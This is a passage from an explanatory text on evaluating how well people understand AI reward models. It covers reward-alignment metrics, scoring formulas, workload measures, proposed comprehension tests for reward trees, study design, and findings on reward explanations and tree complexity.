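*Validating metrics for reward alignment in human-autonomy teaming* (Sanneman and Shah, 2023) tested the metrics in an experiment with people. Reward alignment is how closely a person's idea of the reward matches the agent's. A low score after an explanation means the person has misunderstood the agent. The same metrics can also measure how well an agent has learned a reward from a person, in which case a low score means the agent is wrong about the reward.

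They then ran a factor analysis, which identifies scores that rise and fall together across participants. It produced the two components that Sanneman reports, one for features and one for policies.

A factor analysis also gives each score a loading, which measures how closely the score follows a component. In the simplest case, a component with a loading of 0.8 accounts for 0.8² = 64% of the variation in a score, and one with a loading of 0.4 accounts for only 16%. *An Information Bottleneck Characterization of the Understanding-Workload Tradeoff in Human-Centered Explainable AI* (Sanneman, Tucker and Shah, 2024) reports weaker loadings for policy tasks than for feature tasks, and suggests this is probably because participants also have to turn the reward into a plan. More of a policy score therefore comes from other sources, such as planning skill or luck, so a study needs more questions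 or more people to measure the component equally well.

The two components are a good reason to publish feature and policy scores separately, but they may partly reflect the form of the questions. Both feature tasks use lists and rankings, while both policy tasks use trajectories, so someone who reads maps well could do better on both policy tasks without understanding the reward any better. The evidence would be stronger if people with high policy scores were also better at a practical job, such as rejecting a faulty reward model before training.

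### Scoring a ranking

The 2024 experiments used a simpler feature task, in which participants only ranked features by importance. The score compared pairs of features and left out the statements about which features the agent uses.

Suppose the true ranking is A, B, C and a participant answers A, C, B. The true ranking contains the statements A > B, A > C and B > C, and the answer contains A > B, A > C and C > B. The two sets share two of their four distinct statements, so the score is 2/4 = 0.5, even though the participant got two of the three comparisons right. A wrong comparison counts against the participant twice because it leaves out a true statement and adds a false one.

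The 2021 formula gives the same answer a higher score because it also counts the names of the features. The participant named all three correctly, so the sets share five of seven statements, for a score of 0.71. The table compares the three ways of scoring, assuming the participant always names the right features.

| Answer | Comparisons right | 2024 formula | 2021 formula |
|---|---|---|---|
| A, B, C | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
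| A, C, B | 0.67 | 0.50 | 0.71 |
| A first, no opinion on B and C | 0.67 | 0.67 | 0.83 |
| C, B, A | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.33 |
| Average of random orders | 0.50 | 0.40 | 0.63 |

A score of 0.6 is therefore well above chance under the 2024 formula and slightly below it under the 2021 one. A participant who knows only that A comes first scores higher on average by guessing the order of B and C than by ranking them as tied (0.75 against 0.67 under the 2024 formula, and 0.86 against 0.83 under the 2021 one), so researchers should state in the instructions whether ties are allowed.

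The scores in the 2024 experiments are hard to interpret on their own. In one experiment, participants read heat maps of the rewards on a grid of 25 squares. The line that Sanneman and colleagues fitted to the ranking scores reaches only 0.35 for a heat map that shows the reward exactly. Random orders average at least 0.33 under the scoring formula, however many items there are. But participants were clearly not guessing, because their scores fell as the heat maps became less accurate. Ties may have lowered the scores. The scores can show which heat maps worked better, but a score of 0.35 doesn't mean that participants understood 35% of the reward.

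A ranking also leaves out how much more one feature matters than another. Weights of 10, 9 and 1 give the same ranking as weights of 10, 2 and 1. If the ranking depends only on the size of each weight, it leaves out the sign as well. Someone who wrongly thinks the delivery robot is rewarded for being near people could still get full marks by ranking distance from people as the most important feature.

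### Scoring a demonstration

The 2024 experiments also changed the formula for demonstrations. The new one includes the lowest possible return, G_worst:

BD = 1 − (G_best − G_human) / (G_best − G_worst)

Suppose a participant demonstrates a ten-step run for the delivery robot with a return of 7. The best possible return is 10 × 2 = 20 and the worst is 10 × −5 = −50. The 2021 formula gives 1 − 13/20 = 0.35. The 2024 formula gives 1 − 13/70, or about 0.81. If one study used the 2021 formula and another used the 2024 formula, readers could mistake this difference for the effect of a better explanation.

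The 2021 formula also depends on the arbitrary level of the rewards. Adding the same number to every leaf changes the score but not which ten-step run is best.

| Change to every leaf | Demonstration | Best | Worst | 2021 formula | 2024 formula |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 7 | 20 | −50 | 0.35 | 0.81 |
| Add 5 | 57 | 70 | 0 | 0.81 | 0.81 |
| Subtract 3 | −23 | −10 | −80 | 2.30 | 0.81 |

In the last row, the 2021 formula scores a flawed demonstration above 1, which is the score for a perfect one. The worst possible demonstration would get 8. Subtracting 2 from every leaf would make the best return 0, so the formula would divide by zero. The 2021 formula therefore can't be used with trees like those Bewley and colleagues grew for the landing task, where all the rewards are negative.

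The 2024 formula avoids these problems for runs of equal length, but it gives mediocre demonstrations high scores if the worst case is very bad. A robot that stands still for all ten steps with nobody nearby has a return of −10 and a score of 0.57. Trajectory Y scores 0.83, but the same trajectory would score 0.98 if the penalty for being near a person were −50 instead of −5.

Researchers can avoid this confusion by publishing the returns along with the best and worst possible returns and the average for people who have not seen the reward model. Anyone can then calculate either score. For example, if people who had not seen the tree averaged −10 and the best possible return was 20, a return of 7 would be 17/30, or 57%, of the way from that average to the best.

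### Workload and self-rated understanding

Workload is the mental effort a task demands relative to the effort a person has available. Researchers commonly measure it with the NASA Task Load Index, a questionnaire people fill in after a task. They rate the task's mental demand, physical demand and time pressure, and their own effort, frustration and performance.

In the original version, people answer each question with a number from 0 to 100, then compare the six factors in all 15 possible pairs and judge which of the two mattered more. These judgements set the weights for an average. Many researchers skip the comparisons and use a plain average or sum, so the same answers can produce very different scores. For example, someone might give 70 for mental demand, 5 for physical demand, 30 for time pressure, 60 for effort, 25 for frustration and 20 for performance, where 0 means perfect. The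 sum is 210 and the plain average is 35. If the comparisons give weights of 5, 0, 3, 4, 2 and 1, the weighted average is 50.

In their 2024 study, Sanneman and colleagues evidently summed the workload ratings, because the fitted workload in their second experiment, which explained rewards for different colours, starts at about 156, too high for an average. They asked the workload questions after each scenario, alongside the comprehension questions, so the answers may reflect the effort of both reading and using the explanation.

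Low workload does not mean that a person has understood. A reader who looks only at the first question of a tree will find it easy. Someone who is wrong but confident will also report good performance on the performance question, which lowers the workload score. Sanneman and colleagues cite experiments in which explanations lowered workload, raised it, or made little difference. *An Empirical Study of Reward Explanations With Human-Robot Interaction Applications* (2022) measured workload alongside a set of comprehension tasks and found that showing people the complete reward supported understanding but came with higher workload.

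Self-rated understanding has a similar weakness, because people can't report mistakes they don't know they are making. Suppose someone reads the −5 in the delivery robot's tree and concludes that the robot will always wait for a person to move. That reader may rate their understanding 7 out of 7, even though the robot will squeeze past if the wait is three steps or longer. Only a question with a known answer would reveal the mistake.

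Ratings and test scores can agree. In the study by Muslimani and colleagues, 10 of the 11 practitioners felt that the alignment score had improved their understanding and reduced mental demand, and their choices between reward functions did improve. But eight liked the version with an added chart best, although the chart raised the share of correct choices only from 93% to 95%. So a preference for one format may be a poor measure of how much it helps.

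Confidence ratings are more useful when readers rate each answer separately. Two readers may both get 60% of the questions right, but one may be unsure of the answers that turn out to be wrong, and so know when to check the tree again, while the other is equally sure of everything.

### A proposed test for reward trees

A reward tree has no feature weights to rank. In the delivery robot's tree, the question "How important is speed?" has no single answer. Speed has no effect when a person is within a metre. Otherwise, going faster first raises the reward from −1 to +2 and then lowers it to −2. The preference and demonstration tasks still work because they use only returns, but the feature tasks need replacing.

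The five tasks below are a proposal and have not been validated as a test. They draw partly on a study of explanations by Lage and colleagues, which Sanneman and Shah describe. People in that study predicted a system's output, checked a given output, and considered what would happen if the input were different.

| Task | Example for the delivery robot | Correct answer |
|---|---|---|
| Trace a step | A person is 0.8 m away and the speed is 1 m/s. What is the reward? | −5 |
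| Predict a return | Nobody is near, and the speeds in four steps are 0.1, 1.0, 1.4 and 1.6 m/s. What is the return? | 1 |
| Change the score | Nobody is near, and the speed is 1.6 m/s. What is the smallest change of speed that makes the reward positive? | Slow to just under 1.5 m/s |
| Rank the leaves | Put the four situations in order, from highest reward to lowest | Normal driving, near standstill, speeding, near a person |
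| Find a wrong rule | A copy of the tree gives +3 for speeding. Is anything wrong, and if so, where? | The leaf for speeding |

Tracing tests whether people can follow the questions in order. In the example, someone who skips the first question and goes straight to speed will answer +2. Some steps should fall exactly on a threshold. At 1.5 m/s, for example, the answer to "is the speed under 1.5 m/s?" is no, so the reward is −2. The steps should also be spread evenly across the leaves, because if 80% fell in one leaf, a participant could score 80% by giving the same answer every time.

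Predicting a return requires arithmetic as well as tracing, so participants should have a calculator. Otherwise the test partly measures how well they can add. The question should give raw measurements such as speed and distance, not the names of the leaves, so that researchers can tell which step led to a wrong answer.

For some questions about changing the score, the correct answer should be "no such change". If a person is within a metre of the robot, changing the speed makes no difference, and a reader who knows this understands that the speed rules apply only on one branch. In the table's example, a reader who proposes slowing from 1.6 to 0.1 m/s has found a change that raises the reward, but only to −1.

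Participants should rank the leaves after the tree is hidden or before they see the leaf values, because ranking is trivial when the values are visible. If a participant swaps near standstill and speeding, five of the six pairwise comparisons are right, or 83%. The 2024 formula scores the same ranking 5/7, or 0.71, and Kendall's τ, the rank correlation used earlier for reward models, is (5 − 1)/6 = 0.67. Kendall's τ is probably the best choice here because random rankings average 0.

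The planted-fault task is closest to an auditor's job. Participants need a description of what the agent is supposed to do so they can judge whether a rule is wrong. The faults should include missing rules as well as strange ones. For example, researchers could remove the question about people from the delivery robot's tree and see which participants notice that it is missing.

Some participants should get a tree without a fault. If 28 of 40 participants find the fault in the altered tree and 12 of another 40 report a fault in the correct one, the detection rate is 70% and the false-alarm rate is 30%. Participants who suspect every tree would raise both rates. Naming the wrong leaf in a faulty tree should count as a miss.

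Besides these five tasks, the test needs questions about behaviour to measure policy understanding. For example, one could ask what a well-trained robot would do if a person blocked the corridor for two steps, and what it would do if the person blocked it for three.

For a differentiable tree, the answer key has to use the kind of output, soft or hard, that the agent trained on. In the earlier example of a robot near its destination, the soft output was 0.6 and the hard output was 1. If the agent trained on soft outputs, a participant who answers 1 has followed the more likely branch correctly but predicted the wrong reward.

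### Designing the study

The study needs a control group that gets the task description and the questions but not the reward model. People already know a lot about robots and corridors, and the control group's scores show how well they can answer from that knowledge alone. *Explainable Artificial Intelligence* (2022) compared several types of explanation, including decision trees, and had a condition without explanations. *Explaining Reinforcement Learning to Mere Mortals* split 124 participants into four groups, including a control, to test two kinds of explanation of an agent in a strategy game.

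A control group with no explanation has less to read, which could affect its workload and attention. Sanneman and colleagues dealt with this in their 2024 experiments by making some heat maps from irrelevant information. For example, some maps divided the grid into vertical strips by horizontal position, although the reward depended on something else. These maps could be as detailed as the useful ones but contained less information about the reward. A study of reward trees could do the same with a tree that splits on the time of day and gives the average reward in each leaf.

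Reading time affects the scores, so researchers should fix it or record it. A four-leaf tree that people understand in 30 seconds and a 20-leaf tree that takes them five minutes could both yield 90% correct answers. Sanneman and colleagues set no time limit, and participants took an average of 19.5 minutes for the grid survey and 28 for the colour survey. If the real users will be busy with something else, participants should be too. Sanneman and Shah planned a condition in which participants also had to monitor a robot crossing rocky ground.

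Whether participants should see the tree while answering questions depends on how it will be used. An auditor will have it on screen, so keeping it visible during the test is realistic. Someone who meets the robot in a corridor has to rely on memory. The position of the explanation also matters. In the 2024 grid experiment, participants saw the heat map on the same grid where they planned their route. In the colour experiment, they had to read the values from a separate chart and apply them to the route. More accurate explanations led to clearly better routes only in the grid experiment, and Sanneman and colleagues suggest that the extra step in the colour experiment is one reason.

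Experts are scarce, so studies with them tend to be small and their results imprecise. Muslimani and colleagues tested 11 practitioners, and the 95% confidence interval for the share who did no better than chance runs from roughly 28% to 79%. Lay participants are easier to recruit, but they may fail to understand an aircraft tree only because they don't know what a closing speed is. Each type of reader needs its own control group, because an engineer may answer many of the questions from experience.

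Lucky guesses are common when a question has few possible answers. On ten questions with two options each, about 5% of people who guess every answer get at least eight right. In the colour experiment, some participants found the best route even though their explanation contained no useful information, and Sanneman and colleagues mainly blame such guesses for the lack of a clear relationship between the quality of the explanation and the quality of the route. One remedy is to adjust the scores:

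adjusted score = (score − chance) / (1 − chance)

If a tracing question has four possible answers and participants get 70% right, the score adjusted for guessing is (0.70 − 0.25) / 0.75 = 0.60. The chance level is harder to calculate for a demonstration, so the control group's average is a better baseline.

Participants may also fail because they did not understand the task itself. Sanneman and colleagues ran pilot studies to make sure that people could solve the route problems, and showed participants examples with correct answers before the test. They offered $20 bonuses to the highest scorers, which gave people a reason to try. They also asked about colour-blindness because the heat maps depended on colour.

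Attention checks catch people who click through an online survey without reading it. Sanneman and colleagues placed one before the two scenarios and one after. They excluded six of 51 participants from the grid experiment and two of 47 from the colour experiment, for failing a check or leaving answers incomplete. A check, such as an instruction to select a particular answer, should be easy for anyone paying attention. If researchers excluded people for getting a question about the tree wrong, they would remove the readers who had not understood it and make the tree look clearer than it is.

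The sample size a study needs depends on the comparison. The 2024 experiments each tested 15 versions of the explanation, with at least three responses planned for each version. That is enough to look for a trend across all 15, but not to tell which of two similar versions is better. In the planted-fault task, if 60% of readers find a fault in one kind of tree and 75% find it in another, a study would need about 150 readers per group to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5% significance level. If the rates were 50% and 80%, about 40 per group would be enough.

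Adding people helps more than asking each person more questions. Ten answers from one reader are not independent, since someone who misreads the first question of the tree will get many answers wrong. Sanneman and colleagues used a statistical model that gives each participant their own baseline, so that a person who always reports a high workload doesn't distort the comparison. Each participant saw two scenarios, in an order that varied from person to person so that practice would not favour either one. The planted-fault task is harder to repeat, because readers who have found one fault will look for another.

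## What tests with people have found about explaining rewards

A person can learn what an agent's reward favours by reading the reward itself or by watching the agent. In 2021, Sanneman and Shah divided these two approaches into six types of explanation and planned a series of experiments to compare them. The plan covered only linear rewards, which are weighted sums of features.

| Type of explanation | What the person sees |
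|---|---|
| Direct reward | Every feature and its weight |
| Feature subset | A few of the features and their weights |
| Abstraction | Groups of features, with one weight for each group |
| Demonstrations | The trajectories with the highest and lowest returns |
| Policy summary | The agent's behaviour in a few important situations |
| Decomposed rewards | How much of each kind of reward the agent expects from an action |

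For a policy summary, a situation is important if the best action there is worth much more than the worst. For example, a delivery robot two metres from a person is in a more important situation than one in an empty lobby. A wrong move can lower the robot's reward on the next step by 7 points near the person (−5 instead of +2), but by at most 4 in the lobby (−2 instead of +2).

Sanneman and Shah predicted that explanations of features and weights would work better in simple domains and explanations through behaviour in complex ones. One of their concerns was that people might struggle to think about a long list of weights at once.

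### Direct, grouped and behaviour-based explanations

*An Empirical Study of Reward Explanations With Human-Robot Interaction Applications* varied the number of features in the reward. With more features, people understood the reward less well and reported a higher workload. Showing the reward directly was effective at every level of complexity. Abstractions helped people understand the reward better than any other approach except showing it directly. For the more complex rewards, participants shown abstractions also reported a lower workload and gave better ratings.

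These results don't support the prediction that behaviour would explain complex rewards best, at least where complexity means the number of features. A domain can also be complex because it has many possible states or because its features are hard to interpret, and behaviour might help more in those cases.

An abstraction saves effort by grouping features and ignoring the differences within each group. Suppose a linear reward subtracts 5 for each step near a person and 3 for each step near a glass door. An abstraction might merge people and doors into one "safety" feature with a penalty of 4. A reader who relies on it will predict that the robot would rather spend two steps near a person (−8) than three near a door (−12). The true totals are −10 and −9, so the robot does the opposite. This error matters only if the reader has to compare people with doors.

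Demonstrations require more inference from the viewer. Lee (2024), in a thesis on teaching rewards to people through demonstrations, argues that people infer rewards from behaviour in a way that resembles inverse reinforcement learning, in which an algorithm works out a reward from demonstrations. But a demonstration that is informative for an algorithm can be hard for a person to learn from, and Lee criticises the standard method for ignoring this.

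In the robot's corridor, suppose an observer knows every leaf value except the one for being near a person. The robot waits two steps for one person to move, but squeezes past another who would have blocked the way for three. Each step of waiting loses 3 points, so the close pass must lose between 6 and 9, and the missing value must lie between −7 and −4. An algorithm can find this range at once, but a human observer would have to notice the two cases, know how long the second person was going to stay, and do the same arithmetic.

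Sanneman's thesis describes further experiments in which people had several tasks to do while receiving the explanation, or in which the number of agents sharing the work varied. Sanneman and Shah had predicted that a second task would lower understanding without changing which type of explanation worked best. Across all the experiments, Sanneman finds a trade-off between giving people direct, complete information about the reward and limiting their workload. Abstractions were a promising compromise, but they had to suit the domain, the context and the user.

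People also rated scenarios with more agents more favourably. Sanneman suggests that simple, separate plans for many agents may be easier to interpret than complicated plans for a few. The ratings were subjective, so they don't show that people could predict what a larger team would do.

### Explaining what an agent expects

Two other groups of researchers tested reward-decomposition bars, which split the reward an agent expects from each action into its different kinds. Suppose a person is going to block the delivery robot's corridor for three steps. The bars for the next four steps would have these values:

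| Kind of reward | Wait for the person | Squeeze past now |
|---|---|---|
| Normal driving | 2 | 6 |
| Standing still | −3 | 0 |
| Close to a person | 0 | −5 |
| **Total** | **−1** | **1** |

Here the bars show the sums that readers tend to get wrong when they work from the leaf values. The robot squeezes past because it gains four more points from driving and avoids losing three by not standing still, which together outweigh the five it loses. But the bars cover only one situation. If the person were going to move after two steps, waiting would total 2 and be the better choice.

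In *Mental Models of Mere Mortals with Explanations of Reinforcement Learning*, Anderson, Dodge and colleagues (2020) tested bars of this kind in a laboratory with 124 people with no training in AI. They built a simple strategy game so that every participant would consider the same 14 decisions by the agent. One group saw reward bars, another saw saliency maps of what the agent was attending to, a third saw both, and a fourth saw neither. Participants predicted the agent's actions, gave their reasons, and at the end described how the agent worked.

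Only the group that saw both explanations described the agent significantly better than the group that saw neither. This does not show that seeing both was significantly better than seeing either one alone, which is a separate comparison. With only 31 people in each group, a comparison of two groups had an 80% chance of detecting a difference of about 0.7 standard deviations, so the experiment could have missed a moderate effect of the bars or the maps.

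Participants who saw both explanations also reported a disproportionately high workload, and in some situations they predicted the agent's next action worse than every other group. An explanation can therefore improve people's general account of an agent and still mislead them about a particular decision.

A good explanation can still involve a high workload. Anderson and colleagues distinguish the effort of solving the problem itself, the effort of learning and applying the explanation, and wasted effort, such as hunting for missing information. They think only wasted effort is worth minimising. The NASA Task Load Index, which they used, doesn't separate useful effort from wasted effort. The higher workload that Sanneman and Shah found with complete rewards could therefore come partly from the effort of learning more.

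In this kind of explanation, the designer specifies the types of reward, such as damage to enemies or to allies, and the total reward is their sum. The agent learns how much of each type to expect. A strange bar may therefore come from a badly designed reward or a bad estimate by the agent, and the bar alone doesn't show which.

Amitai, Septon and Amir (2023), in *Explaining Reinforcement Learning Agents Through Counterfactual Action Outcomes*, combined reward bars with a display of what would have happened if the agent had acted differently. Their agent drives a simulated car on a motorway and has no destination. They gave it rewards for changing lanes, driving fast and staying in the right-most lane, and a penalty for crashing. They trained three agents, weighting the three positive rewards differently so that the agents would drive in noticeably different ways.

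At each step, the program simulates the car taking its second-best action and then following its usual policy for seven steps. The display shows this alternative as a red rectangle moving away from the real car. Someone who sees the real car stay in a slow right-hand lane while the red one overtakes can infer that the agent gives more weight to the lane than to speed, at least in that traffic.

A participant can't watch every such pair, so the program selected four. It compared the agent's estimates of future reward at the end of each path and favoured the pairs with the largest difference. If the estimates were 12 for the real path and 5 for the alternative, the pair scored 7. Amitai and colleagues set the number of pairs after pilot studies in which longer summaries took more time and increased cognitive load.

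Participants then ranked the agent's preferences. In both studies by Amitai and colleagues, people who saw the display and the reward bars together did better than people who saw only one. The display shows the consequences of a choice, and the bars show how much the agent values them.

The ranking task measures how well participants understood the features, not whether they could predict what the car would do in unfamiliar traffic. The three agents were also designed to differ, which makes their preferences easier to tell apart. An auditor looking for one slightly wrong weight would have a harder task.

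### Choosing between reward functions

Muslimani and colleagues asked 11 practitioners to choose the better of two designed reward functions. When the practitioners could see only the functions, they chose correctly 65% of the time. People can therefore still make many mistakes with a direct explanation, even when it is the best of several types.

The score that helped them is the Trajectory Alignment Coefficient. It needs the expert's ranking of trajectories but not a known true reward, and potential shaping doesn't change it.

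The score reduced the practitioners' reported workload by a factor of 1.5, and nine of them (82%) preferred having it. Muslimani and colleagues also report that it raised the success rate by 41%, which appears to be a relative increase, since the rate rose from 65% to about 93%.

These choices don't show that the practitioners understood the functions any better, because someone who always picked the function with the higher score, without examining either one, would also have done well. Picking by score may be enough for a designer who only has to choose between two candidates.

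The score would not be enough for an auditor, because it depends on which trajectories the expert has ranked. Suppose two versions of the delivery robot's tree differ only in leaf D, which gives −2 for speeding in one version and +3 in the other. If no ranked trajectory includes speeding, both versions get the same score, but someone who reads the trees can see the difference immediately.

### Teaching a robot what it has not learned

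Sanneman and Shah originally wanted to explain an agent's reward to help people teach the agent. Two studies have since tested whether people teach a robot better when given a short explanation of what it has not learned. In both, the robot learned a linear reward from people.

In *Robots That Know What to Ask* (Merker, Walker and Bobu, 2026), people guided a robot arm as it carried a mug across a table. The reward had four features: how upright the mug was, its height above the table, and its distances from a laptop and from a person. A demonstrator who concentrates on some features may neglect others, and the robot then learns the wrong weights for the neglected ones.

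The program checks how much each feature varies across demonstrations to find features the person may have neglected. If the mug passes the laptop at 29, 30 and 31 cm in three demonstrations, the person was probably controlling that distance. If it passes at 10, 35 and 60 cm, the person may have neglected the laptop or may not care about it. Some features naturally vary more than others, so the program compares each spread with simulations in which the robot either pursued or ignored that feature. It then names the feature whose role is still unclear and prompts the person for more demonstrations.

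Twelve people each worked under three conditions. Before giving new demonstrations, they received no guidance, watched the robot act on the reward it had learned so far, or received a message naming the neglected feature. They did this for two tasks, giving three demonstrations each time. The neglected feature was the person in one task and the laptop in the other. The researchers then added the new demonstrations to the old ones, retrained the reward and measured the change.

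| Before the new demonstrations | Average change in normalised reward |
|---|---|
| No guidance | −0.018 |
| Watching the robot | −0.016 |
| A message naming the feature | +0.021 |

The message led to significantly better results than either alternative (p < 0.001 for both), while watching the robot was no better than having no guidance (p = 0.966). The benefit was small, since a change of 0.021 is about 2% of the range of true rewards among the test trajectories.

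In the demonstration condition, watching the robot did not lead participants to correct the aim it had missed, even though the researchers had told them all four aims at the start and reminded them before each condition. They may not have noticed the problem, or they may have noticed it but not known how to demonstrate the correction.

Two aspects of the design limit the result. The message always named the right feature, whereas a real detector will sometimes be wrong. After a message, the program also assumed that people had attended closely to the named feature, and it used the new demonstrations mainly to learn about that feature. The improvement therefore comes from the message and this weighting together.

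In a second study, *Asking Smarter Questions* (Merker, Walker and Bobu, 2026) replaced the extra demonstrations with preference labels. Participants made ten choices for each of two tasks, each time picking the better of two simulated trajectories shown by the robot. Some participants might find this easier because they don't have to produce good behaviour themselves.

Another 12 people each worked under four conditions, with and without each of two changes. One change was a message that named the neglected feature and asked the participant to focus on it. The other was a better way to choose the questions, in which the robot kept what it had learned about the other relevant features but discarded its estimate for the neglected one. It therefore tended to pick pairs of trajectories that differed in the neglected feature.

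The better questions and the message each significantly improved the learned reward after ten answers, and each strengthened the other's effect (p = 0.002 for the interaction). Partial eta squared, the share of variation that a factor explains once the other factors are set aside, was 0.92 for the better questions and 0.87 for the message. As in the first study, the researchers supplied the right feature, and the program treated people who had received the message as attending only to that feature, so part of the message's effect came from how the program interpreted the answers.

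With the message, participants also found the questions easier to answer (p = 0.002), said they better understood the purpose of the questions (p = 0.026) and reported lower workload (p = 0.002). They did not feel significantly more able to express what the robot needed to learn (p = 0.113). On average, they ranked the conditions with a message higher overall, but the difference was not significant.

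This is the opposite of the workload result for complete rewards and for the combined bars and saliency maps. That is probably because those explanations gave people more to consider, while the message told them which one of four features to look at.

Some participants disliked the narrower focus. One was unsure how much priority to give the named feature over the rest, and another preferred to balance the features themselves. Simulations in the same paper suggest that their objections were reasonable. When a simulated person considered only one neglected feature, the learned reward improved over the first few questions and then got worse.

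But such answers don't show how the named feature compares with the others. The program also requires the squares of the weights to add up to no more than 1. Suppose the robot has learned a weight of 0.6 for distance from the laptop. If answers about the person then raise the person's weight to 0.9, the squares add up to 0.36 + 0.81 = 1.17, which is over the limit. The laptop weight must fall to about 0.44 or lower, although nobody has said that the laptop matters less. Merker and colleagues suggest widening the focus as the robot learns, but they have not yet tested when to do so.

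They also compared the workload of people who answered questions with that of people in the first study who gave demonstrations after a message. Average physical demand was 3.8 for questions and 31.7 for demonstrations. Overall workload was 17.4 for questions and 24.2 for demonstrations, but this difference was not significant with two separate groups of 12, and most of it disappeared when physical demand was left out. Answering questions evidently spares people the effort of moving a heavy arm, but it is less clear whether it reduces mental effort.

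### Understanding a reward and using it

An explanation can improve people's performance on one task without improving it on another. Anderson and colleagues found that people given explanations wrote better descriptions but made some worse predictions. In the colour experiment by Sanneman and colleagues, more accurate explanations improved people's rankings of features but did not clearly improve their routes. Similarly, in an earlier study of a music recommender, which Anderson and colleagues cite, participants understood explanations of how the system used features less well than explanations of which features it used.

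Performance can also improve without much understanding of the reward. A teacher who learns that the robot is uncertain about the laptop can give a better demonstration without knowing any of the four weights. A practitioner can pick the better reward function from a score. Such results are good evidence that a tool helps with its task, but a designer who wants people to check the reward itself would need to test separately whether they can.

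Across the studies, showing people behaviour worked best when something else helped them interpret it. Watching the robot arm made no measurable difference on its own, whereas the motorway display helped most when reward bars accompanied it. The comparison is loose, because one study measured demonstrations and the other rankings, but it fits Lee's point that a demonstration can be informative in principle and still be hard to learn from.

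Anderson and colleagues also describe an experiment that comes closer to an auditor's job. Greydanus and colleagues added "hint" pixels to the screen of a video game and trained agents that relied on them. Saliency maps helped people without AI expertise detect these agents by showing that they attended to the wrong part of the screen. However, the fault was in the agents' policies, and a wrong reward may not be visible in a saliency map.

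The rewards in these experiments were mostly short sums of terms the researchers had chosen. The two robot studies used learned rewards, but participants heard about only one feature at a time. No experiment gave people a learned reward tree to read. The success of direct explanations is a reason to show readers the whole tree, but results from weighted sums may not apply because a tree has no fixed weight for each feature.

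## Whether a model's size and form predict comprehension

Papers on reward trees usually report the number of leaves and let readers assume that a tree with fewer leaves is easier to understand. Without a test of people reading a learned reward tree, the best evidence comes from experiments with other trees and rules, and from two in which people read heat maps of rewards.

Algorithms used complexity in place of comprehensibility before reward trees existed. Piltaver (2014), in *Comprehensibility of classification trees*, notes that most do so, counting the leaves in a tree, the conditions in a set of rules or the connections in a neural network. Piltaver accepts that complexity is related to comprehensibility, but cites user studies in which measures based on complexity alone were too simple and led to models that people could not understand.

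A tree with one leaf has the best possible leaf count, and anyone can read it, but it gives every step the same reward and contains nothing about what people wanted. Less extreme pruning can also do harm. If it removed the question about people from the delivery robot's tree, the tree would have three leaves instead of four, but a reader might look for the rule that keeps the robot away from people and not find it.

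### One reward model in several forms

Leaf count also depends on how the model is written down. The delivery robot's tree first tests whether a person is closer than 1 m, and it has four leaves. A tree that tested speed first would give every step the same reward but have six leaves, because it would have to repeat the test for people under each range of speed.

Separate rules are another option. The rule for leaf A has one condition, the rules for B and D have two each, and the rule for C has three ("nobody near, speed at least 0.2 m/s, speed under 1.5 m/s"). That makes eight conditions, compared with three questions in the original tree. A decision table has a cell for each combination:

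| | Speed under 0.2 m/s | 0.2 to under 1.5 m/s | 1.5 m/s or more |
|---|---|---|---|
| **A person is nearer than 1 m** | −5 | −5 | −5 |
| **Nobody near** | −1 | +2 | −2 |

The table clearly shows that speed has no effect near a person. But tables grow quickly as features are added. Five features with three ranges each would need 3⁵ = 243 cells, while a tree can skip combinations that make no difference.

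In *An empirical evaluation of the comprehensibility of decision table, tree and rule based predictive models* (2011), Huysmans and colleagues measured how accurately, quickly and confidently people answered questions about each form of model. Decision tables did best on all three measures, and participants also preferred them for ease of use. This shows that a model's form can matter separately from its content. However, the participants were inexperienced, and a result for models small enough to fit in a table may not hold for a reward model with 17 leaves and several features.

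### Total size and path length

A reader finds the reward for one step by following only one path through the tree. Two trees with the same number of leaves can have paths of very different lengths. In a balanced tree with 16 leaves, every path has four questions. In a chain with 16 leaves, where each question has a leaf on one side and the rest of the tree on the other, paths have from one to 15 questions, with an average of 8.4 over the leaves.

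The average over leaves can mislead, however, because steps don't fall evenly among them. If half the steps leave the chain at the first question, half the rest at the second, and so on, a step needs about two questions on average. The chain is then quicker to use than the balanced tree, although a few steps take much longer.

In the delivery robot's tree, reaching leaf A takes one question, B takes two, and C and D take three each. Trajectory X has one step in A, two in B and seven in C, so finding the reward for every step takes 1 × 1 + 2 × 2 + 7 × 3 = 26 questions, or 2.6 per step. Trajectory Y also averages 2.6 questions per step.

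A reader's mistakes accumulate with each question. If a reader gets each question wrong 2% of the time, independently, they will reach the right leaf for a step in C 94% of the time (0.98³) but get all ten steps of X right only 59% of the time (0.98²⁶). In the 16-leaf chain, they would reach the deepest leaves correctly 74% of the time. The 2% is invented, but a real error rate would have the same effect, so questions about returns should be much more sensitive to path length than questions about single steps.

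The best direct evidence for this distinction comes from *What makes classification trees comprehensible* (2016). Piltaver, Luštrek and colleagues varied the properties of classification trees in a survey with 98 questions and 69 respondents. The most important influence on comprehensibility was question depth, which they remark that researchers usually overlook. Question depth is the depth of the deepest leaf a person needs to answer the question. In the same tree, a question about a person 0.8 m from the robot has a depth of one, and a question about speeding has a depth of three.

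Piltaver and colleagues also propose two measures for a whole tree. The first is a weighted sum of the depths of the leaves. If each leaf is weighted by its share of the recorded steps, the delivery robot's tree scores 2.6. The second measure replaces each leaf's depth with the total number of branches at the questions on the way to that leaf. In reward trees with yes-or-no questions, every question has two branches, so the second score is twice the first, 5.2 for the robot's tree, and both measures rank such trees in the same order.

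Neither number replaces leaf count in an audit, because someone looking for a wrong rule has to check every leaf, including those that recorded steps rarely reach. The low-altitude leaf in the jet example held so few steps that its depth would barely affect the weighted average. Comparing every pair of leaves takes six comparisons for four leaves and 190 for 20.

### Other things that make rules hard to read

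Piltaver (2014), a companion paper on the design of the survey, lists several findings from earlier user tests. A few long rules are harder to understand than a larger number of shorter ones, even if the total size is the same. For example, two rules with six conditions each would be harder than four rules with three each. Rules also become harder to understand as they include more variables and constants.

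One of the earlier tests compared the output of several learning algorithms and found decision trees more comprehensible than rules. Larger trees were less comprehensible in some cases. But the trees in that test were simple, and Piltaver suspects that users rated some of them lower because the trees conflicted with what they already knew.

Disagreement of this kind would distort ratings of reward models. The driving tree gave more reward for facing away from the goal, which contradicts common sense. Readers might therefore rate it as hard to understand, even though they understood it well enough to notice the fault.

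In *An Evaluation of the Human-Interpretability of Explanation* (2019), Lage and colleagues varied three kinds of complexity: the length of an explanation, the number of newly defined concepts in it and the repetition of terms. Greater complexity generally slowed people down, and new concepts had a larger effect than repeated terms. This is a problem for using leaf count to measure how comprehensible a reward tree is. Specially designed features, such as the left-right offset between two jets, can shorten the tree but introduce new concepts, and leaf count treats them the same as familiar features like altitude.

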